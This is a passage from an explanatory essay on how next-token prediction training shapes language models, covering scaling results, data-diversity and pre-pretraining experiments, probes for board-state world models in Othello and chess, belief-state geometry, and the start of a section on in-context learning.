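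Wei reported how performance on 202 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, changed with scale. Performance rose smoothly on 29 per cent of the tasks, stayed low and then rose sharply on 33 per cent, and stayed flat on 22 per cent. On 13 per cent it showed no clear relationship with scale, and on 2.5 per cent the larger models did worse. In one example, two smaller versions of GPT-3 were asked to translate an English sentence into Spanish and repeated it in English, while the next larger version translated it.

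Some sharp rises in scores may occur because the test accepts only a complete answer, which makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model has an equal and independent chance of getting each digit of 1776 right. At 50 per cent per digit, it gets the whole number right about 6 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent, about 66 per cent of the time.

Tokens that are hard to predict also contribute most of the average loss. When Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models token by token, losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the total came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. An ability that matters a great deal to users may hardly affect the loss on those tokens.

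Low loss doesn't guarantee good generated text either. Delétang and colleagues point out that small errors often accumulate when a model continues from its own output, though in practice models with lower loss often generate better text.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023) that a model trained to predict human writing need not be limited to the writers' abilities. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The author chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads the product first has to find the primes to predict what follows, and for large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to do that.

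He gave several other examples. A scientific paper reports the results of an experiment, and predicting those results may take more knowledge of nature than the researchers had before they ran the experiment. Writers also make mistakes, and a good predictor has to anticipate which ones. A person may spend hours on a passage that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

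The argument refutes the claim that prediction has a built-in ceiling at human ability, because a model at the level of the best human writer would still have divergence left to remove. But the prime numbers also show how little this reveals about real models. Once the product is on the page, only the order of the primes is undetermined, so the entropy of the rest of the line is at most about 1 bit. The definition of entropy ignores how much computation is needed to find the primes.

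Several people made this objection in the replies to *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. One argued that knowing what would minimize a loss tells you very little about what a system will do. Another saw no reason to think existing architectures could predict that well with a realistic model size and amount of training data. Yudkowsky answered that he had only been disputing the idea that training on human text limits a model to human abilities.

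That defence is fair, but it leaves his conclusion quite modest. Even when a skill would reduce the loss, training may not produce it, either because the network can't do the computation or because gradient descent doesn't lead there. And if lists of numbers with their prime factors are rare in the training data, a model has little to gain from learning to factor, and on the quantization account it will learn thousands of more common skills first.

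## Experiments that keep the loss and change the data

To test fairly how much the corpus matters, researchers would train identical networks on different data, with the same loss and the same amount of computation. Several studies since late 2025 come close, but none is perfect, because changing the data usually brings other changes, such as cleaner text or fewer repetitions of each example.

### From one data source to twenty

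The most direct comparison uses numbers instead of text. Wu, Yu and Yang (2026), in *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, trained a network called UNICON to forecast measurements from systems such as road networks and river basins. They represent each system as a graph, a set of linked points such as traffic sensors. The network receives a few examples from one system, each pairing a stretch of past measurements with what came next, and then predicts what follows a new stretch. Its loss is the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values), which differs from a language model's prediction loss but is just as narrow.

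Wu and colleagues trained versions of the network on 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 data sources, with the same architecture, number of parameters and total computation. The single-source models did well on their own source and poorly elsewhere. Adding sources improved forecasts for systems outside the training data, including three from fields that no training source covered: air quality, visits to Wikipedia's mathematics pages, and disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field during a storm in May 2024. On the Wikipedia data, the 20-source model did about as well as a network that the team had trained on that dataset alone.

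The 20-source model spent only about a twentieth of its training on each source, yet on traffic and river flow it came close to networks that had spent the whole budget on one of those sources. A single-source network that stopped after a twentieth of the budget did much worse. The 20-source model must therefore have learned something from the other 19 sources that also helped with traffic.

The number of sources and the number of fields rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety mattered. The team built two ten-source corpora, one with extra sources from the same five fields and one with more kinds of system, but the comparison they report between the two covers traffic and river flow, which were in both corpora. The single-source models probably also saw the same records more often, which may have hurt their performance elsewhere. The new fields weren't completely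 unfamiliar, either. For example, air quality depends partly on the weather, and the largest corpus included weather data.

### A language model from before the web

For text, the closest comparison is between talkie and its "modern twin", two models with the same architecture and trained with the same amount of computation. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They trained the twin on web pages.

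The twin did better on average. The two models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie was clearly behind on knowledge. Some of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The team also measured talkie's loss per byte on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

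Programming was a harder test because Python did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues trained several pairs of models on old and modern text and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. Each prompt included a few sample functions, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The modern models, whose training data included code, did far better. The old-text models solved a few problems, and the share they solved rose slowly as the team used more computation to train them.

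All of their correct programs were a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. One prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus. The team thinks this suggests that it understands inverse functions. That may be too generous, since a model that merely copies examples with small variations could also find this change in 100 attempts.

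The results fit Drexler's argument that a system's abilities depend on the information it receives. Text from before 1931 contains plenty of grammar and arithmetic but no software, and talkie's abilities roughly match, although it wrote a few simple programs.

Two flaws in the old text make the comparison less certain, and they push in opposite directions:

- **Scanning errors.** All the old text had to come from scans of printed pages, and the software that reads them makes many mistakes. In separate experiments, the team found that models trained on conventional scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Some of talkie's disadvantage therefore comes from garbled text and not from what the text is about.
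- **Leaked modern text.** The corpus contains some later material, which can get in through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. The model knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Leaks like these could make a corpus of old text seem more useful than it is.

The old corpus is also broad, since it covers most of what people wrote about in 1930. The experiment therefore compares two broad corpora and can't show how a model would do if trained on only one subject. In April 2026 the team was training a larger successor at about the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could eventually collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

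### Training on patterns before text

Other researchers have started training language models on data that aren't about anything. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state step by step according to the states of their neighbours. They generated the data as follows:

1. A program creates a small neural network with random weights, which serves as the rule for updating the cells. It also fills a 12 × 12 grid at random, with each cell in one of ten states.
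2. It applies the rule repeatedly and records the grid after each step.
3. It cuts every grid into blocks of 2 × 2 cells and treats each block as a token. Four cells with ten possible states give 10⁴ possible blocks, so the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens.
4. It discards any sequence that an ordinary compression program can shrink to half its size or less, because the pattern is too simple.

A transformer then learns to predict the next token in these sequences. Each sequence has its own rule, so the model must infer the rule from earlier tokens to predict later ones. After 164 million tokens, the team replaced the parts of the model tied to the automata vocabulary and began normal pretraining on text. Researchers call the first stage "pre-pretraining".

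The models that had started with automata learned language better. On web text, they reached a perplexity of 13.82, compared with 14.66 for models that started from random weights, a difference of about 0.09 bits per token. Across web text, mathematics and code, their perplexity was usually 4 to 6 per cent lower, and they reached the other models' final loss up to 1.6 times faster. They did better at every size the team tried, from 400 million to 3 billion parameters.

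Starting with ordinary text was less effective than starting with automata. Lee and colleagues gave some models 1.6 billion tokens of web text in the first stage, about ten times as much data as the automata models received, and let them keep everything they had learned about the vocabulary. The automata models still reached a perplexity about 5 per cent lower than models that started with educational web pages. The researchers suggest that text is repetitive and that models first learn its shallow, local patterns, while each automaton sequence presents a new rule.

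Even simpler data can help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on short sequences of random symbols, each followed by the same symbols sorted or with duplicates removed. With about 2 million tokens of this data, a model needed only 55 per cent of the usual web text, or 67 per cent of the usual code, to reach the same loss. With about 10 million tokens, it needed 86 per cent of the usual mathematics text. The effect persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

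Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the patterns mattered by shuffling the symbols within each sequence. Shuffling keeps the symbols' frequencies but destroys the pattern, and it removed the benefit on a set of small algorithmic tests. Different patterns helped with different skills. Training on balanced brackets raised a small model's accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10 to 98 per cent, while training on a simple cellular automaton prepared it better for adding numbers written in reverse.

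### Lower loss without better skills

It is less clear that these gains in loss improve abilities. In the automata study, the share of school mathematics problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On HumanEval, the differences were not statistically significant. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, the automata models did much better with four attempts (36.5 against 25.9 per cent) but no better with one.

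Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, found even less improvement in skills. They trained small models first on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata or protein sequences, and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Music and grammars gave some of the largest reductions in loss, and the best models needed only about 60 per cent of the usual number of tokens. But scores on language tests improved by only about one percentage point, if at all.

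Their results also conflict with the finding that automata are better preparation than text. English Wikipedia in the first stage beat all the non-linguistic data by a wide margin. One possible reason is that they used much less text in the main stage, which would make any extra text more valuable. Their automata were also less varied, coming from about 1,820 rules, whereas the earlier study's 164 million tokens would have come from at least 80,000 rules if no sequence was repeated. Nobody has yet tested which difference matters.

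Some of the benefit may not depend on patterns in the data. Veitsman and colleagues found that even sequences of random numbers slightly lowered the later loss on language. Jiang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests that patterns are necessary, but it used small algorithmic tasks, not text. The studies also disagree about which parts of the network hold the useful structure. Lee and colleagues found it mainly in the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, those layers mattered most for code, but for ordinary language, keeping the layers that process each position separately worked better.

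Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tested the effect in a training run that was much longer relative to the model's size. They trained a 254-million-parameter model first on formal proofs and then on about 100 billion tokens of text. A program generated the proofs from 247 patterns of logical inference, such as deducing Q from P and "if P then Q". By the end of training, perplexity was 11.07, compared with 11.18 without the proofs. This improvement of only 1 per cent suggests that a small model given enough text can eventually learn most of what the proofs would have taught it.

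The difference in skills was larger. Across 17 simple language tasks, the model trained first on proofs averaged 87.4 per cent and the ordinary model 77.3 per cent. A model trained first on sequences of brackets scored only 80.3 per cent, although it had the same perplexity, and therefore the same loss, as the proof-trained model.

The comparison with the ordinary model is somewhat unfair, though. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with a first stage had reached 80 per cent, which excluded any task that only the ordinary model did well on. They also tested the sorting and merging data, which gave a score of 76.8 per cent, no better than having no first stage. But they used 2.5 billion tokens of it, over a thousand times the amount that had worked well for Jiang and colleagues, who had found that more data was not always better.

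### When diversity pays off

All of these studies changed many features of the data at once. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) used an artificial language to change just one. The language has 100 "facts", each a pair of symbols that belong together, like a country and its capital. It also has ten templates that supply the surrounding symbols, like ten ways of writing a sentence. All the facts and all the templates appear about equally often in every model's training data. The only difference is how many templates each fact appears in, which ranges from one to nine.

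The researchers then tested whether the models could complete a fact in a template where they had never seen it. After about 3,000 training steps, the models with an intermediate level of diversity did best. Models with high diversity learned more slowly at first but had overtaken the rest by about 16,000 steps. When each fact appeared in only one or two templates, most models never learned to recall it in a new one, however long they trained. The exception was a version of the language in which the facts always occupied the same positions.

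The failing models still recalled the facts almost perfectly in the templates they had trained on. They were also large enough to do better. Behnia and colleagues argue that at every level of diversity, weights that recall every fact in every template also reach the lowest possible training loss. With too little diversity, training produced different weights that fitted the training data just as well.

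This qualifies the argument that the lowest loss requires the true probabilities. The argument applies only to contexts that occur in the data, so two models with equally low training loss can behave very differently in new contexts. The networks in this study were tiny, with four layers and 32 numbers per token vector, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to large models. But the problem doesn't depend on size, because no finite corpus contains every context.

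### Subject breadth and task diversity

"Broad data" can refer to subject breadth, the range of things the data are about, or to task diversity, the number and variety of rules that generate the sequences. A list of capital cities, chemical symbols and composers' birthdays covers many subjects, but predicting it mostly takes one skill, recalling facts. Predicting an algebra textbook takes many skills, even though the book covers only one subject.

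| Training data | Subjects | Rules behind the sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One of UNICON's traffic datasets | One | One road network |
| All 20 of UNICON's sources | Nine fields | 20 systems |
| English text from before 1931 | Most of what people then wrote about | Very many, but no software |
| Cellular automata | None | A new one for every sequence |
| Procedural data | None | Usually one per model |

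Web text has both kinds of breadth, so GPT-3's success can't show which one matters more. The newer experiments begin to separate them. Talkie's results suggest that knowledge depends on subject breadth. The automata have no subject matter, so any benefit from training on them must come from practice in finding and applying rules.

Training on a single rule can also produce this kind of benefit. In most of their experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained each model on one procedure, such as removing duplicates, and it still learned language from much less text. The symbols changed from one sequence to the next, so the model may have learned a general way to look back through a sequence and compare its elements. Some mixtures of two procedures worked better than either alone, though.

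More complex rules aren't always better. Lee and colleagues found that web text benefited most from the automata that were hardest to compress, while code benefited most from simpler ones. This roughly matches how compressible the corpora are, since a standard program compressed the code to 32 per cent of its original size but the web text only to 60–70 per cent. As the team added data, the gains from automata with two cell states kept growing, while those from automata with ten or more levelled off.

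A model trained only on automata also learns no language. It can't predict English words, because its vocabulary consists of blocks of cells. In the web-text experiment, the model then trained on 9 billion tokens of English, more than 50 times the amount of automata data. The automata stage speeds up that learning but doesn't replace it. Lee and colleagues hope that most training will one day use synthetic data, with a small amount of text to teach the meanings of words, but they haven't yet tested this.

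## Whether sequence predictors learn the world behind their data

A written record of a board game lists the moves but doesn't show the board. A model could predict the next move well from such a record by working out where the pieces stand and applying the rules to that position. It could also learn thousands of partial regularities, such as which moves tend to follow which, without representing the position. Only the first approach uses a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced the data. The difference affects how well a model generalizes, because a world model should still work in positions that the training data never covered.

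Nobody can write down the state and rules behind web text, so most of the evidence comes from narrow corpora, where researchers know the rules and can check a model against them.

### Reading a board from a network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from where the disc is placed.

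Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, and nothing in the input showed that the squares formed a grid. After training, the model's most likely next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained another model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This second model's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

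They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the finished model's activations (the numbers in its layers as it processes a sequence) whether each square was empty, black or white. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activations must contain information about the board. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

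A model may contain information that it doesn't use, so the team also altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour reversed, and then let the network finish its computation. Judged against the altered board, the predicted moves contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, which is hard to explain by memorized sequences.

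In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler representation in the same network. They trained linear probes to label discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 to 99.6 per cent. To change a disc in the network's representation of the board, they only had to add one vector to the activations in each layer. The earlier linear probes had failed because of the labels the researchers chose, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a network lacks the information.

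Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it doesn't always work out the board first. With few empty squares left, a simple rule about neighbouring discs may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so they suggested that the network has more than one way of finding a move.

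### From random games to human ones

These successes came from a model trained on random games, but the same methods worked badly on an Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the roughly 130,000 human games were too few. He trained a 50-million-parameter model on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. Each token was one of the 32 characters needed for chess notation.

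The model's moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and it won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. All 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares from the model's activations, compared with 74.7 per cent from those of an untrained network.

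Karvonen then found pieces that the model was about to move and subtracted their vectors from its activations to erase them from this internal board. After the edit, 92 per cent of the model's moves were legal on a real board without the erased piece, up from 40.5 per cent. The edits also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct.

The model also represented the players' skill, although the game records it was trained on did not include this information. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a vector for high skill raised the model's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. One explanation Karvonen offers for the lower win rate is that the model predicts the moves of weak players after such an opening, since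 strong players rarely reach such positions.

### Valid routes on an impossible map

A model can predict legal moves at a high rate without having learned much about the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, nearly every position allows a move in any column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one-seventh will predict a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions without any information about the board. They prove that a model must have recovered all the rules if it allows exactly the legal tokens after every sequence, but a model that nearly does so may have recovered very little.

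"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tested whether sequence predictors learn the world behind their data, using Manhattan's streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by compass directions for every step of a route. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three almost always predicted a possible next turn.

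Next they checked whether each model's predictions depended only on the driver's current location and destination. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible. The compression score measures how often a model treats two such routes alike, and a model with the true map would score 1. The team also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones.

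| Training routes | Location read by a probe | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The compression score is strict. If a model allows even one continuation after only one of the two routes, the pair counts as a failure, so a model with a good map could score badly because of a few random errors. Vafa and colleagues checked for this by reconstructing a street map from the routes the random-walk model generated. The map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

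They applied the same tests to the two Othello models that Li's team had built. The one trained on random games did well and played nearly perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games failed at once. The loss was the same in both cases, but random games cover many more kinds of position, including ones that good players would avoid. (The random corpus was also far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate variety.)

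### The inductive bias probe

A world model should also help with new tasks. Newton's laws don't only predict orbits, for instance, but also give the forces on the planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea, which they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to generalize in one way and not another when its data allow both. For a game, the test works as follows:

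1. The researchers choose a world model to test for, which assigns every sequence to a state. In Othello the state is the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same one.
2. They invent a task whose answer depends only on the state, by giving each state a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. They train the finished model a little further on a few examples of this task.
4. They record its answers for sequences that weren't among the examples.
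5. They repeat this with many invented tasks and compare the answers. Two sequences that lead to the same state should get the same answer every time, while two that lead to different states should often get different ones.

The new sequences have no single right answer, because the examples don't determine the values of many states. The test measures only whether the model generalizes from state to state or by some other similarity.

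Learning to predict Othello moves did not help the transformer on either measure. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, while an identical network with no earlier training scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.62 and the other network scored 0.84. The researchers think the models sort positions by which moves are legal next. When they trained some of the models to write out the board, the boards often had wrong discs but allowed exactly the right moves. A model can therefore predict well after recovering only "enough of" the board, as the researchers put it.

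In their most striking experiment, on orbits, the researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with planet and sun positions written as tokens. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact match). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

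The model predicted forces badly, even for our own solar system. To find out what rule it was following, the team used a program that searches for a formula that fits the data. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When the team gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

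That comparison is somewhat harsh. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contained almost no information about one of the two masses in the law. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model without the planet's mass could still have learned that the force weakens with distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance at all. Kepler predicted orbits from their elliptical shapes before anyone had a theory of gravity, and the prediction loss didn't require the model to go further than he did.

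### Forcing illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for games that would make a chess model fail, rather than testing it on typical games. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample proves it unsound. They trained 24 models of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods, and found counterexamples for every model.

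The strongest adversary is a program that plays White. On each turn it chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. When the same model played both sides, with White restricted to legal moves, it made an illegal move as Black in only 17 per cent of games. Models trained on the largest sets of games had made legal predictions at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary tests.

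The next-token model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess looked sounder when games started from openings in its training data, with the same adversary succeeding in just under 40 per cent of them. When games began with 60 random legal moves instead, the adversary succeeded 86 per cent of the time. Models trained on human games learn to predict good moves, which keeps them near familiar positions and hides their errors in unfamiliar ones.

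Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that in most of their models, the board that a probe reads has no causal role in choosing moves. An attack designed to confuse the probe was much weaker than one designed to produce illegal moves. They then calculated how to change the activations to improve the probe's answer, and how to change them to improve the next-token prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles, so improving one result barely affected the other.

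This result and the successful edits in Othello and chess come from different parts of the network, so they may not conflict. Balogh and Jelasity took their probe's input from the last layer, just before the model outputs its prediction. Li's team had their best results when they began editing around the middle of the network, and Karvonen recovered the board most accurately from layer 12 of 16 in the larger model. By the last layer, a network may already have used the board to predict a move. The newer result is therefore good evidence about the last layer but much weaker evidence about earlier layers.

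### Tracking a state that nobody can see

In chess and Othello, the moves so far determine the position exactly, but most text only partly reveals the situation behind it. For example, a reader may have to guess from a few sentences whether a reviewer liked a film. The best predictor then has to keep a probability for each possible hidden state and revise those probabilities with every token. In the theory of optimal prediction, this set of probabilities is called a belief state, a mathematical term that doesn't imply the predictor believes anything.

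Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. In A it prints a 1 with probability 0.8, and in B with probability 0.2. Otherwise it prints a 0. After each symbol it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. Let b be the probability that the source is in A. When the symbol x appears, the new value is

b′ = [0.9 × b × p(x | A) + 0.1 × (1 − b) × p(x | B)] / [b × p(x | A) + (1 − b) × p(x | B)]

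The denominator is the total probability of seeing x. The numerator adds up the two ways of ending in A, which are starting in A and staying, or starting in B and switching.

If b starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.74 after a 1, and the probability that the next symbol is also a 1 is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. After a second 1, b is about 0.84. If a 0 follows, b falls to 0.55. The same symbols in the order 0, 1, 1 give 0.77, because more recent symbols are stronger evidence about the current state. A predictor that only counted the 1s would therefore have a higher loss than necessary.

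In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states inside trained transformers. Their first source had three hidden states, so every belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an optimal predictor passes through form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the last layer reproduced this fractal. It disappeared when the team shuffled which belief went with which sequence, so the fitting method wasn't creating the pattern by itself.

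Belief states also contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. Another of their examples is a process that outputs 0, then 1, then 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. Suppose a predictor starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If it sees 0 then 1, the next symbol is random and the one after that is always 0. If it sees 1 then 0, the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that treated the two cases as the same would predict the next symbol equally well but the following one worse.

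The team tested this with a source that generates two random symbols and then a third that depends on both. Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). Training to predict the next token had made the network keep information about later tokens.

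The sources in these experiments had at most five hidden states and three symbols. Shai and colleagues also point out that they showed only that the network contains belief states, not that it calculates them by an update rule like the one above. A board game or natural language has too many possible states for a network to represent every belief separately, so the network would have to compress them. The theory describes a predictor with the lowest possible loss, which must keep the whole Othello board because any disc may affect a later move. The models in the inductive bias experiments had a very low loss but not the lowest possible, and they seem to have kept less.

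### Outplaying the players in the records

Even without a complete world model, a predictor can sometimes outperform the people it learned to predict. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models only on games between players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500.

They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that adjusts a model's probabilities before a program draws a token from them. At a temperature of 1 the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. Suppose 40 of 100 players would find the best move in some position, and the other 60 would split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost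 every time near 0, because each mistake has a probability of only 10 per cent.

Low temperature thus works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, where every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a model that exactly reproduces the average player can't outperform the best one without low temperature or a similar way of favoring the most likely moves. The improvement also depends on the players making different mistakes, because a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which the team attributes to less diverse data.

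None of these models gained any skill outside its game. Karvonen's model could output only the 32 characters of chess notation, and learning anything else would not have helped it predict its training data. The narrowness comes from the data, since a model trained on web text uses the same loss function.

### Places and dates in text models

Researchers can't compare the whole of a model trained on ordinary text with known rules, but they can probe it for particular facts. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave models of Meta's Llama 2 family the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Linear probes could estimate where each place was and when each person lived, each artwork was made and each news event happened. The models had learned these rough maps and timelines from text alone.

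The maps are harder to interpret. Writers often mention nearby towns together, so statistics about which names appear near each other already contain much geographic information. Louwerse and Zwaan made this point in 2009, and Louwerse and Benesh later did the same for Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. A probe could recover coordinates from such associations whether or not the model uses those coordinates to answer a question about a journey. A map is also only a set of facts, without the rules for how a situation changes that a world model of chess would need.

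Later work has found other orderly arrangements. Shai's team cite a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues in which language models represented the days of the week in a circle, consistent with the way the week repeats.

Tests of consistency have been less favourable. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. With complete clues, GPT-4 solved every one. They then compared sets of clues that leave the same arrangements open. For example, "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" describe the same seating, so the same further statements are possible after each. On this test, GPT-4's compression score was only 0.21, and the highest in the results table was 0.53 (though they write that no model exceeded 0.40). These models date from 2024 or earlier, and most had been through post-training, so the scores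 don't show what pretraining alone produces or how current models would do. Yan and colleagues, whom the 2025 paper cites, similarly found that language models made inconsistent predictions about a molecule when given it in different notations.

### World model or collection of heuristics

The two descriptions can both fit the same network. A network could work out an accurate board by combining hundreds of small rules, each for one pattern of discs. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies, one of Othello-GPT and one of models doing arithmetic, that found internal computations of roughly this kind, called "bags of heuristics". An intervention can also succeed in such a network, because later layers may use the board regardless of how earlier layers computed it.

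There is strong evidence that game-playing models track the state of the board, since probes read it almost perfectly and edits to it change the moves. The evidence that they have learned the rules in general form is much weaker. When Balogh and Jelasity used an adversary to try to confuse the probe of the model trained on 10 million random games, 86 per cent of the illegal moves that followed were also illegal on the board decoded by the probe. In most of these failures, the model could have rejected the move if it had applied the rules to the board in its own activations.

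Combining these methods could be more decisive. Researchers could force a model into an illegal move and then correct any wrong squares in its middle layers, where edits have worked before. If the move became legal, the model had lost track of the board, whereas a move that stayed illegal would mean it had the right position but the wrong rules. None of the studies above ran this experiment.

They do suggest what makes a model more consistent. Balogh and Jelasity's models became harder to defeat with more training games. The Manhattan models improved when trained on wandering routes instead of the shortest ones, although that corpus was also larger. Efficient routes almost never show what happens after a wrong turn, so a model trained on them can reach a low prediction loss without learning it.

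## How prediction training produces a model that learns from its prompt

A model trained on chess game records can store the rules in its weights because they are the same in every game, but each document on the web has its own names, definitions and conventions. A novel has characters who appear nowhere else, and a manual defines its own abbreviations. To predict the later parts of such a document well, a model has to learn these details from the earlier parts while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and it also works on examples and instructions in a prompt.

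### GPT-3's few-shot results

The ability first attracted wide attention in 2020, with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested the model with three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts added one worked example, and few-shot prompts contained as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
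| Remove inserted symbols ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" to "succession") | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Undo a rotation of the letters ("lyinevitab" to "inevitably") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Undo a reversal ("stcejbo" to "objects") | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples helped only a little with trivia, presumably because the answer to one question rarely helps with the next. They helped much more with the first two word puzzles, which are so artificial that they probably never appeared in the training text. The model could not work out reversed words, however many examples it had. One likely reason is that a token often covers most of a word, so the model has no direct access to the letters.

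Brown and colleagues weren't sure whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognizing tasks it had already learned in training. They thought it depended on the task. Translation must come from pretraining, since a few sentence pairs aren't enough to learn French, but the model probably learned word puzzles from the prompt.

### Two ways to predict a coin

A simple example makes this distinction exact. Suppose every training sequence records the tosses of a single coin, and each sequence uses a new coin whose bias (its probability of heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A predictor has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. By Bayes' rule it should weight each possible bias p by the probability of those tosses, which is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³, and then take the weighted average of p:

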